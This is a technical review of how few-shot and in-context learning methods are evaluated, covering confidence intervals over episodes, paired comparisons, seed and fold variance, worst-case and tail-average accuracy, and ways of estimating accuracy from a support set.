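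The training loss and the score on known tasks may both keep improving after generalisation to new tasks has peaked, so neither shows when the peak has passed. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily whatever the number of training tasks, while the test loss rises if there are few tasks and falls if there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds that generalisation lasts longer when training is more varied. Testers therefore need to score several copies of the network, saved at different points in training, on validation tasks it never trained on.

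However, stopping as soon as the validation loss rises can end training too early. Some of the networks that Kirsch and colleagues trained made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps, while they memorised small regularities in the training data and their loss on new tasks rose. Then the loss suddenly dropped and they began to generalise. With more tasks or smaller batches, some networks were still stuck after 50,000 steps, so failure on new tasks can also mean that training was too short.

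A model that fails on new tasks late in training may still be able to learn them. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to do regression in context and then overfitted to its training tasks. Removing some of the memorised information from its weights recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new tasks, but made it less accurate on the training tasks.

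### From small networks to language models

The thresholds don't transfer to large models. In these experiments alone, they range from 94 tasks to more than 16,000, depending on the problem and the network. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. In the regression experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so even a network well above the threshold has only been shown to learn more tasks of the same kind. The tests on clothing and Japanese characters go further, but they still use ten classes and the same format.

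The effect of model size is also hard to extrapolate. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. But Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that larger language models were better at learning new connections between inputs and labels. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, and measured this ability separately from recognising a familiar task. Learning also improved with more examples, while recognition didn't improve with size or with more examples.

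Both findings can be right. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network has to be large enough to learn new tasks, while extra size also makes more room for storing old ones. If text contains far more tasks than any of these models can store, the first effect could outweigh the second, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Language models also don't show the single rise and fall seen in many of the small networks. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) followed two open models, MiniCPM-2B and Amber-7B, through training. Recognition and learning fluctuated, and often one improved while the other got worse, which fits the idea that stored knowledge and learning compete during training. A language model's result at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at the next. Combining the checkpoint best at recognition with the checkpoint best at learning significantly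 improved in-context learning.

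## How uncertain is an average over episodes?

To compare two methods, two saved copies of a network, or accuracy before and after the support examples, researchers compare averages over episodes. They usually report each average with a 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar a \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{E}}$$

Here $E$ is the number of episodes, often 600, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes. If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points, 600 episodes give an interval of ±0.8 percentage points.

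The formula treats every episode as independent evidence, but testers draw all their episodes from one fixed collection. The Aircraft test in Meta-Dataset, for example, has 1,500 photographs. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 episodes use each photograph about 40 times. If the testers drew 60,000 episodes, the interval would shrink to ±0.08, even though the episodes would still come from the same 1,500 photographs.

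The formula correctly gives the range to expect if someone repeated the test with new episodes from the same images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) call this a *closed* confidence interval in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*. Estimating how well a method recognises aircraft in general requires an *open* confidence interval, which is the range to expect if someone also collected new test data.

### Two sources of variance

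Suppose researchers repeat a whole evaluation many times, each time with a freshly collected set of test images. Their averages will differ partly because they draw different episodes and partly because some collections are easier than others. The two parts add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a) = \frac{\sigma^2}{E} + \tau^2$$

The first term comes from sampling episodes, and drawing more episodes reduces only this term. In the second term, $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across collections, of the average over all the episodes a collection could supply. The table shows the intervals for $\sigma = 10$ and an invented but plausible $\tau = 1.5$.

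| Episodes | Closed interval | Open interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±1.96 | ±3.53 |
| 600 | ±0.80 | ±3.05 |
| 10,000 | ±0.20 | ±2.95 |
| No limit | 0 | ±2.94 |

With 600 episodes, the closed interval is about a quarter as wide as the open one. Drawing 10,000 episodes makes the closed interval much narrower but hardly changes the real uncertainty.

In practice $\tau$ is hard to measure because the testers have only one collection. It is easier to measure when all the queries come from one fixed test set, as in *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which tests a system that recognises events such as walking or knocking from vibrations along an optical fibre. The system averaged 96.81% over 20 support sets, all tested on the same 720 images, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points between support sets. Treating each image as an independent trial gave a standard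 error of 0.65 points, and combining the two gave 0.78 points for a single support set.

Averaging over 20 support sets reduces the first part but not the second, so the total falls only to about 0.66, which gives an interval of ±1.3. The interval from the support sets alone is ±0.2.

### Episodes that share no images

Lafargue and colleagues estimated open intervals by removing each episode's images from the collection before drawing the next, so that no image was used twice. They stopped when fewer than five classes had enough images left. They then applied the usual formula, with a correction for small numbers of episodes, and compared the result with that of 600 ordinary episodes. The table gives percentage accuracy for one of their systems, which fits a simple classifier (logistic regression) to features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. All episodes are 5-way 5-shot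 with 15 queries per class.

| Test source | Images | Images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Common objects | 151,545 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
| QuickDraw sketches | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

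The intervals differ in width mostly because they use different numbers of episodes. Aircraft has only enough photographs for 15 episodes without reuse. The closed interval of ±0.85 implies that $\sigma$ is about 10.6 points. With 15 episodes, that $\sigma$ would give roughly ±5.9, close to the ±5.59 in the table.

QuickDraw's open interval is narrower than its closed one because the dataset is so large. Six hundred episodes use at most 60,000 of its 7.7 million sketches, so they hardly overlap, and the two kinds of interval would be almost the same for that number of episodes. Without the limit of 600, the researchers could draw more episodes, which narrows the interval. An interval of ±0.36 implies about 2,000 episodes.

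Over all nine sources and four systems in the paper's table, the open intervals are about four times as wide as the closed ones. The paper's text states the reverse, that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones.

The ±5.59 for Aircraft probably overstates the uncertainty of an ordinary score. It comes from an average over 15 episodes that use each photograph once, so in only one combination. An ordinary score averages over 600 overlapping episodes, which use the same photographs in many combinations, so it is a steadier estimate of how the method does on aircraft in general. Its uncertainty therefore lies between ±0.85 and ±5.59.

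Even the open interval is too narrow, because the episodes share classes, though not images. Aircraft has 15 test classes with 100 photographs each, so each class appears in about five of the 15 episodes. New photographs of the same 15 kinds of aircraft are a weaker test than new kinds of aircraft. Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of 20 test classes could put the wrong network ahead even over 20,000 episodes, and avoiding repeated images wouldn't have helped.

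The averages in the two columns also differ by more than chance would explain. Accuracy on traffic signs fell by six points, and both intervals are narrower than ±1. When testers remove images as they go, the smallest classes run out first and later episodes contain only the largest ones, so the two procedures weight the classes differently and their averages measure slightly different things. The largest classes of traffic signs may well be harder to tell apart, which could explain the drop.

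Heavy reuse of small datasets remains common. Rashid, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors*, compared six pretrained networks on three collections of skin photographs, the smallest with 228 images. A 2-way 10-shot episode used 70 of these, so at most three episodes could be drawn without reusing an image. The researchers drew 100 episodes, described them as independent, and reported intervals of about ±1 point. VGG16 scored highest at 71.0%, followed by MobileNetV2 at 67.4%.

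Those narrow intervals don't establish that VGG16 would be better for other patients. If each of the 228 images were simply easy or hard for a network, the choice of images alone would give each score an interval of about ±6 points. VGG16 may still be better, since both networks were tested on images from the same collection.

### Scoring two methods on the same episodes

Researchers can make a comparison more precise without new data by scoring both methods on the same episodes. Five similar aircraft are hard to tell apart for almost any system, and a *paired* comparison cancels this shared difficulty. If $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the accuracies of the two methods on episode $e$, the testers compute the difference $a_e - b_e$ for every episode and then the interval for the average difference. The variance of the difference is

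$$\mathrm{Var}(a_e - b_e) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' accuracies across episodes. On separate episodes, $\rho$ is zero. For two systems tested on the same traffic-sign episodes, Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675. If both methods have the same spread $\sigma$, the variance falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the standard deviation of the difference falls by a factor of

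$$\sqrt{1 - 0.675} \approx 0.57$$

Using shared episodes makes the interval for the difference 43% narrower. With $\sigma = 10$, an interval of ±0.5 requires about 1,000 shared episodes, or about 3,100 separate episodes for each method.

Pairing improves even more on the common practice of checking whether two intervals overlap. If each method's interval is $\pm h$, the averages must differ by $2h$ before the intervals stop overlapping. With pairing and the same correlation, a difference of about $0.81h$ is enough. For intervals like those on Aircraft, the required lead would drop from about 11 points to 4.5.

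Across nine datasets, Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons on episodes that shared no images. Checking whether confidence intervals overlapped gave a conclusive result in 57 of them, and paired tests did so in 94. *Fine-tuning* retrains the whole feature network for each episode, so it takes far more computation than fitting a classifier to fixed features. In 36 paired comparisons with less computationally demanding methods that used the same pretrained network, fine-tuning was significantly better in four and significantly worse in 14.

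They acknowledge that this verdict depends on the training settings they chose for fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used paired tests, across 6,000 tasks, but combined predictions from several settings. They found that fine-tuning did surprisingly well and that more sophisticated methods often had negligible practical advantages over it. With thousands of episodes, a paired test can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of a difference deserves as much attention as its significance.

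#### A verdict that reversed

Lafargue and colleagues compared two systems on traffic signs and found that the winner depended on how they sampled episodes and compared the results. One system used fine-tuning with DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. The other used CLIP features and assigned each query to the nearest class average, as prototypical networks do. On the usual 600 episodes, the DINO system was significantly better. On episodes that shared no images, the two systems' confidence intervals overlapped, but the CLIP system was significantly better in a paired test on those same episodes.

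The change in sampling explains the reversal more simply than the researchers' conclusion that a method can win on a particular dataset and lose across the wider distribution it came from. Pairing can't have reversed the result, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. But when the testers stopped reusing images, the fine-tuned DINO system lost 9.3 points, from 84.2% to 74.9%, while CLIP with logistic regression lost only 6.0. Both sampling procedures drew on the same pictures and probably differed mainly in how often each class appeared, so the reversal shows that the ranking depends on the mix of classes. Someone choosing a system for real roads would need to know which mix is closer to the one on those roads.

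#### What pairing doesn't fix

A paired interval can still be closed. In *Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices*, Uddin, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared methods for recognising plant diseases with paired tests on 1,000 episodes. They sampled the episodes with replacement but treated the results as independent. They also corrected for making 135 comparisons, which guards against chance findings among many tests but doesn't account for photographs reused across episodes. Their small p-values are therefore good evidence about other episodes from the same photographs but weaker evidence about other photographs.

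Pairing also fails when both methods are nearly perfect. In the benchmark that Lafargue and colleagues propose, two methods built on the same strong features had an average difference of 0.000 ± 0.000 on 1-shot episodes of bird photographs. The methods scored the same in every episode, so the formula gave an uncertainty of zero. But the test had only about 175 episodes. Even if the methods differed in up to about 1.7% of all episodes, it would not be surprising for a sample of that size to include none of them.

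Some recent studies are more careful about what they count as independent evidence. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which compares language models that make several attempts at each task, uses a *bootstrap*. Each of its 1,000 rounds draws a new list of tasks at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the models. Both models are compared on the same list in each round, which keeps the comparison paired. The bootstrap redraws tasks instead of attempts because the question is whether the result would hold for other tasks. By the same reasoning, testers of a few-shot classifier should redraw images if their claim is about new images, and classes if it is about new classes.

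Queries from one episode aren't independent either, because they share a support set. A misleading photograph in that set can lower accuracy on all of them. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using one query per support set. The study had four multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, classify pictures from a few examples, and it reused the same episodes for every model and every type of explanation requested. Accuracy fell from 93.8% when the models gave only a label to 90.1% when they also had to justify it in formal logic.

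The design is sound, but the sample is small. Each condition had 104 different episodes, and four models answered each one, for a total of 416 answers. The drop amounts to about 15 of those answers. A single model had only 26 episodes on a single dataset, so one answer changed its score by almost four points.

### Training runs, class splits and settings

An interval over episodes usually describes one trained network, which is enough for someone who wants to use that network. Anyone claiming that one *training method* beats another also has to account for luck in training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training tasks. The effect can be very large. When Yin and colleagues trained MAML on fixed-label Omniglot, some runs memorised and others learned.

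*ALPINE* (2026), a study of very small few-shot networks, uses five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) and scores 600 episodes for each. For a claim about the training method, the sample is the five runs, and pooling all 3,000 episodes would make the interval too narrow. If the runs' averages had a standard deviation of one point, the interval for the method would be about ±1.2, however many episodes each run received.

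The choice of classes for training and testing adds further variation. Hu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting Target Knowledge from MLLMs for Robust Few-Shot Segmentation*, present a system that outlines an object in a new picture after seeing one outlined example. They divided 80 object classes into four groups, or *folds*, and tested on each fold after training on the other three. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

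| Test classes | 1,000 episodes | 4,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Fold 2 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Fold 3 | 75.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Fold 4 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Mean of the folds | 74.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.0 |

After 4,000 episodes, the mean moved by only 0.2 points, while the folds still differed by about five. Treating the four folds as a small sample of possible test sets gives an interval of roughly ±3.3 points for the mean at 20,000 episodes. This estimate is crude because the folds share most of their training classes, but it shows that little of the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling episodes.

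A thousand episodes were too few for single folds, since the third fold's score dropped by 3.7 points between 1,000 and 4,000 episodes. Hu and colleagues call the effect of the number of episodes slight because the 1,000-episode mean is only 0.8 points above the average of the four means. But that average includes the 1,000-episode mean, which makes the gap smaller. The 1,000-episode mean differs from the 20,000-episode mean by 1.3 points.

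They also repeated the 1,000-episode test with five random seeds. The mean ranged from 72.4 to 74.3, and the score on the first fold from 66.6 to 73.2. The main comparison with other systems uses the default seed, which gave the highest mean of the five both here and on a second dataset. If all seeds were equally likely to give the highest mean, the default seed would do so on both datasets about one time in 25. This may be luck, or the researchers may have made design choices that suited that seed. Their conclusion holds either way, because the best earlier system scored 71.3, but the lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.7 at 20,000 episodes.

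A system's settings can matter more than any of this. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, using nine combinations of settings. Average accuracy over 50 tasks ranged from 42.5% to 71.0%. Researchers often use a large labelled validation set to choose the best combination, but somebody with one labelled picture per class wouldn't have such a set. The best settings also varied from one task to the next, even when the classes were the same.

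Their remedy is to run the method with several settings and combine the predictions, which gave 70.7% on EuroSAT without having to choose among the settings. A method that works only with exactly the right settings scores lower under this procedure, as it probably would in real use.

Reporting several kinds of spread helps only if readers can tell them apart. Uddin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.04 points across five data splits and 2.3 points across episodes, and advise readers to use the larger figure when comparing methods, which is the more cautious choice. But 2.3 points is how much single episodes vary, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 of them would be only 0.07 points. Neither standard deviation measures how much the result would change with other diseases.

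Some of their episode spreads also look too small. One system has an average accuracy of 83.2% and a reported standard deviation between episodes of 1.8 points. If the test episodes had 75 queries, as the training episodes did, chance variation in the queries alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. This check can show that a figure labelled as the spread between episodes is probably something else.

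### How many queries and episodes to draw

If testers reuse images across episodes, extra queries only add computing time, but without reuse each extra query uses up an image that could have gone into another episode. Without reuse, a collection of $M$ images spread evenly over the classes is enough for about $M / (N(K+Q))$ N-way K-shot episodes with $Q$ queries per class.

The variance of accuracy from one episode to the next has two parts. One part, $u$, comes from the choice of classes and support examples, and no number of queries reduces it. The other comes from the choice of queries and shrinks as $w/Q$. Dividing the total by the number of episodes gives

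$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a) \approx \frac{N}{M}\,(K+Q)\left(u + \frac{w}{Q}\right)$$

This is smallest at $Q = \sqrt{Kw/u}$, which Lafargue and colleagues derive in a slightly different form. With fewer queries, each episode is too noisy, and with more, there are too few episodes. On real images, they found the best number of queries to be about one per class for 1-shot episodes, five for 5-shot and seven for 10-shot. The usual 15 is too many in all three cases. The best number doesn't depend on the size of the collection, since $M$ doesn't appear in the formula.

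The formula implies that cutting queries from 15 to five narrows a 5-shot interval by only about 13%, while cutting them from 15 to one roughly halves a 1-shot interval. Combining fewer queries with pairing can narrow intervals considerably. On Aircraft, fine-tuning and logistic regression with CLIP features had separate open intervals of ±5.8 and ±5.6. With shared 5-shot episodes and five queries per class, the interval for their difference was ±1.9. Across all the comparisons, though, pairing accounted for most of the improvement, and choosing the best number of queries raised the number of settled comparisons only from 94 to 97.

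Averaging over very few episodes is a problem under any procedure. Luo and colleagues point out that studies of pretrained models have often averaged over three tasks or even one, without error bars. In their 1-shot tests on EuroSAT, single-task accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80%, so the choice of seed could decide which of two models looked better.

Plotting the average as episodes accumulate can show when there are enough of them. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) does this for multimodal language models on birds, Egyptian hieroglyphs, yoga poses and miniImageNet, with up to 1,000 episodes and a band showing the standard error. Once the curve is flat and the band is narrow, more episodes from the same images will hardly change the score. More episodes may still help compare two very similar methods on those images, but a claim about new classes needs more test classes.

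If researchers publish the accuracy of every episode and the seeds that generate the episodes, others can make paired comparisons later without rerunning the old method. Readers can also see the spread of accuracies and the hardest episodes, which an interval for the mean leaves out. Lafargue and colleagues publish both the accuracies and the seeds for their benchmark.

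## What does the average hide?

Suppose two methods both average 80% on 5-way episodes. The first gets 80% in every episode. The second gets 86% in nine episodes out of ten and 26%, barely better than guessing, in the tenth. After 600 episodes, the usual confidence interval for the second method is about ±1.4 points, so testers know its average quite precisely. But it doesn't score close to 80% in any episode, and one user in ten gets a system that hardly works.

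A user who uploads a few labelled photographs to such a system faces a single episode. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the average is the right measure when a system serves many people and failing a few of them is acceptable, as in personalised photo tagging. In medicine, an episode might be the task of recognising one disease, and a bad episode would then mean misdiagnosing many patients.

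### The worst of 500 episodes

In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) examined 500 5-way 1-shot episodes from miniImageNet. LR-DC, a method that generates extra training examples using similar familiar classes, had an average accuracy of 68.96%, with a confidence interval from 68.07% to 69.85%. Its accuracy was 37.33% on its worst episode and close to 100% on its best. Fu and colleagues propose reporting the accuracy of the worst episode and the average of the ten worst, and also give the average of the hundred worst.

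| Method | Mean | Worst episode | Ten worst | Hundred worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 37.33 | 42.72 | 53.54 |
| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 37.58 | 42.87 | 53.40 |

S2M2_R is 3.64 points behind on the mean but 0.25 points ahead on the worst episode. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that a high average doesn't guarantee a good worst case. But the example is weak. Each episode has 75 queries, so the 0.25-point lead is smaller than the 1.33 points that a single answer is worth. They also copied the means from earlier papers, which used other episodes, and ran the methods themselves only for the worst cases. Another of their tables lists a baseline with a mean of 67.86% and the same three worst-case figures as S2M2_R. If it is the same system, the real gap on the mean is less than one point.

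A better example comes from their own system, which they ran on the same 500 episodes with different numbers of layers retrained. Retraining one more group of layers in each episode left the mean at 62.8% but modestly lowered the average of the ten worst episodes, from 37.6% to 35.4%.

Accuracy on the worst episode is an awkward measure because it depends on how many episodes the testers draw. If accuracies follow a bell curve with LR-DC's mean and spread, the worst of 100 episodes should score about 43%, the worst of 500 about 38%, and the worst of 10,000 about 30%. The ordinary spread between episodes would therefore be expected to produce a result like LR-DC's 37.33%.

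Part of that spread is luck with the queries, so the lowest score in a long list probably belongs to an episode that was both hard and unlucky. More queries per episode would reduce this effect, but Lafargue and colleagues advise drawing few queries when no image is reused. With one query per class, a 5-way episode can only score multiples of 20%, which is too coarse for judging single episodes.

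*On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (Basu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap of about 50 points between the easiest and hardest episodes on three benchmarks. In the hard episodes, the support pictures often differed systematically from the queries. For example, a network that had seen electric guitars on their own tended to fail on photographs that also showed people. As Fu and colleagues also found, the best system on average was not always the best on the hardest episode.

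They also tracked episodes during meta-training. On miniImageNet, final accuracy on the hardest episodes was up to 15 points below its earlier peak, while accuracy on easy ones fell much less. Some of this drop arises because they defined hardness by the trained network's loss, which favours episodes whose accuracy happened to be low at the end of training.

### Searching for bad support sets

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, looked for bad support sets deliberately. They kept the classes of a task fixed and divided the 600 pictures of each class into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 queries. For a 1-shot task, the search works as follows:

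1. Start with one random support picture per class.
2. For the first class, try all 400 candidates in turn, leaving the other classes' pictures unchanged. Keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the queries.
3. Do the same for each of the other classes.
4. Go through all the classes twice more.

In one task, using the worst picture of a snail lowered accuracy to 53.8%. Adding the worst picture of a red pepper lowered it to 37%, and doing the same for the other three classes lowered it to 2.9%. The same search can look for the best pictures instead. The table gives average results over many tasks, in percent.

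| Method and benchmark | Examples per class | Worst found | Random examples | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks, CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.1 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| Prototypical networks, CIFAR-FS | 10 | 27.3 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| Prototypical networks, miniImageNet | 1 | 4.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 |
| Prototypical networks, miniImageNet | 10 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM, miniImageNet | 1 | 4.8 | 59.0 | 80.4 |
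| MetaOptNet, SVM, miniImageNet | 10 | 15.9 | 80.2 | 90.6 |

With the worst single examples, accuracy falls below the 20% expected by chance, presumably because those examples resemble the other classes more than their own. Even with ten examples per class, the worst accuracy was between 8% and 32% for all six methods on all three benchmarks.

Agarwal and colleagues give several reasons to think the harmful pictures are ordinary. The pictures they inspected have correct labels, and most look typical of their class, though the exceptions include a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey picture of a plain. The search also succeeds with ten examples per class, where one odd picture should matter less. There are also many bad sets. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets that the search tried scored below 50%.

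The first reason is the most convincing. Ten pictures are only 2.5% of the 400 candidates, so the search could still be picking unusual ones. The count of bad sets is also not a failure rate, because the search tried most of them after it settled on harmful pictures for other classes.

The features were good enough for accurate classification. On one test task, the worst support set gave 2.9% accuracy, but a simple classifier trained on the same features with all 400 candidates per class got 94.3%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that learning from a few examples is safe only if the classes are compact and much further apart in the network's features than ordinary classification requires.

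Researchers tried to make meta-learners robust to the choice of support set by training on the worst support sets instead of random ones. For MetaOptNet with an SVM on CIFAR-FS, the lowest accuracy found by searching over support sets rose from 9.7% to 93.5% on training tasks, but went from 5.3% to 5.0% on new tasks. The network had become robust only for the classes it trained on. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) concludes from this failure that the reason for the sensitivity remains an open question.

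### How likely is a bad support set?

A worst case found by search overstates the typical risk. The search requires the query labels, and in a 1-shot task it picks the worst of about $400^5 \approx 10^{13}$ possible support sets. Nobody would choose that set by accident, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples are "not prevalent". When Fu and colleagues drew 1-shot episodes from miniImageNet at random, the worst scores of their ten systems ranged from 20% to 41%, even though the classes varied too. The search is more relevant if somebody might choose bad examples on purpose, or if a system needs a guaranteed minimum.

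Random draws are easy to repeat with language models. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gave two models with 7 and 8 billion weights 1,000 random sets of examples for every query, with one example per class. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3 8B was right about two thirds of the time. That average combines 63% of queries that the model got right with almost any examples, 26% that it got wrong with almost any, and only 11% where the result depended much on the examples. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, the result depended much on the examples for 28% of queries.

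In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) varied one random influence at a time, such as the choice of examples or their order, and averaged over the others. For in-context learning, the choice of examples had the largest effect, which shrank as the number of examples grew. But the effect could be small in absolute terms. For the model Zephyr-7B on film reviews, the choice of examples produced a standard deviation of only 0.74 points in F1, a score similar to accuracy.

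Random sampling doesn't cover the case where all of a user's examples are unusual in the same way. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 32 labelled film reviews as examples and changed their wording, for instance from "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" it. They updated the labels so that every example was still correct. When all 32 were altered, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing reviews with neutral facts reduced accuracy much less, so the model hadn't simply lost track of the task. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected.

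#### Percentiles and tail averages

A low percentile is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. The fifth percentile is the accuracy that 95% of episodes reach or exceed. If accuracies follow a bell curve, it would be about 52% for LR-DC. Unlike the worst episode's score, it doesn't keep falling as testers draw more episodes.

A percentile shows how often accuracy falls below a certain level but not how far. The second method in the opening example has a fifth percentile of 26% but a twentieth percentile of 86%, which is better than the first method's 80%. A tail average avoids this problem. If $a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots \le a_{(E)}$ are the accuracies from lowest to highest, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes is

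$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha E}\sum_{e=1}^{\alpha E} a_{(e)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and with $\alpha = 1/E$ it is the worst episode. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the second method gets $(26 + 86)/2 = 56\%$, well below the first method's 80%. The average over the worst 100 of 500 episodes in Fu and colleagues' results is also a tail average with $\alpha = 0.2$, and on this measure LR-DC is again slightly ahead of S2M2_R.

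Researchers also use tail averages as a training goal. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) says meta-training can minimise the average loss over all tasks, the loss on the worst task, or the tail average, which is the average loss over the worst share of tasks. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) reports that minimising the tail average "seldom sacrifices the average performance".

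### Pooling episodes and datasets

An average over episodes of different sizes raises another problem, because 60% is a poor score with two classes and a good one with 20. One remedy is to rescale each accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\tilde a = \frac{a - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

Another is to rank the methods on each test and average the ranks. These choices can produce different winners, as in this invented example with three methods and three tests:

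| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way test | 74 | 80 | 81 |
| 5-way test, easy | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 20-way test | 60 | 51 | 45 |
| Plain mean | **77.0** | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean after rescaling, in percent | 67.4 | **68.6** | 67.6 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.00 | **1.67** |

Method A has the highest plain mean because of its large lead on the 20-way test. Rescaling doubles every difference on the 2-way test but hardly changes those on the 20-way test, so B moves ahead. C has the best average rank because it comes first twice, each time by one point, and ranks don't reflect how far behind it is on the 20-way test.

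The easy test is *saturated*, meaning that all methods score close to 100%. The methods differ by at most two points, so the test has little influence on either mean. But it counts as much as any other test in the average rank, even though the order of the methods on it may be due to chance.

None of these methods is neutral. Rescaling makes chance levels comparable, but it also magnifies random noise in tests with few classes. Even the plain mean requires choosing whether to weight episodes or queries equally. With 15 queries per class, a 20-way episode has 300 queries and a 5-way episode has 75, so averaging over queries gives the 20-way episode four times the weight.

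Wang and colleagues compared random examples with Uprise, a method that looks for suitable examples for each query, on five text datasets with two to six classes. For Llama 3 8B, Uprise was ahead by 0.3 points on the plain mean, 73.6% to 73.3%. After rescaling for chance, random examples were ahead by about 0.1 points. The two methods are practically equal on either average, but Uprise was 6.6 points better at sorting news by topic and 8 points worse on MNLI. Someone with a particular use in mind would learn more from the separate scores.

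### Can users estimate their own accuracy?

If the average is a poor guide to accuracy on a particular episode, users might try to measure their own accuracy, with only the support set as labelled data. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) raised this problem, and Shimabucoro and colleagues tested the standard solutions on 5-way 5-shot episodes, where users have 25 labelled examples.

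*Hold-out* sets some of the examples aside for testing. *Five-fold cross-validation* splits them into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. *Leave-one-out* does the same with single examples. The *bootstrap* trains on examples drawn at random with repeats and tests on those it didn't draw. The researchers compared each estimate with accuracy on a much larger set of queries. These are the results for prototypical networks on miniImageNet, where the true average was 66.1%:

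| Procedure | Average estimate | Average error in a single episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 63.7 | 16.6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 64.0 | 9.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Bootstrap | 37.7 | 26.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation is only two points too low when averaged over all episodes, but it is typically off by nine in a single episode. Its average error ranged from 4.7 to 14 points across methods and benchmarks. Shimabucoro and colleagues are right that the estimates are too rough for risky uses. They also state that every combination of method and procedure is off by more than ten points at least half the time, which can't be true where the average error is 4.7.

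Splitting the examples more cleverly would not help much. Even if a user had 25 fresh labelled examples just for testing, chance alone would make the estimate wrong by about 7.6 points on average, not much better than 9.0.

Leave-one-out does badly for a different reason. Removing one example leaves four in its class and five in each of the others, so the test example always belongs to the smallest class. For MAML on miniImageNet, its accuracy estimates averaged 17%, while the true accuracy was 60%.

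A better estimate needs extra assumptions. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in the network's features. For two round clouds of the same width $\sigma$, with centres a distance $r$ apart, the error rate is

$$P_e = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The difficulty is that a few examples make the centres look too far apart. With $k$ examples per class and $d$ features, the squared distance comes out too large by $2d\sigma^2/k$ on average. Suppose the true distance is $4\sigma$, which gives an error rate of 2.3%. With 512 features and five examples per class, the measured distance would be about $15\sigma$, and the predicted error would be practically zero.

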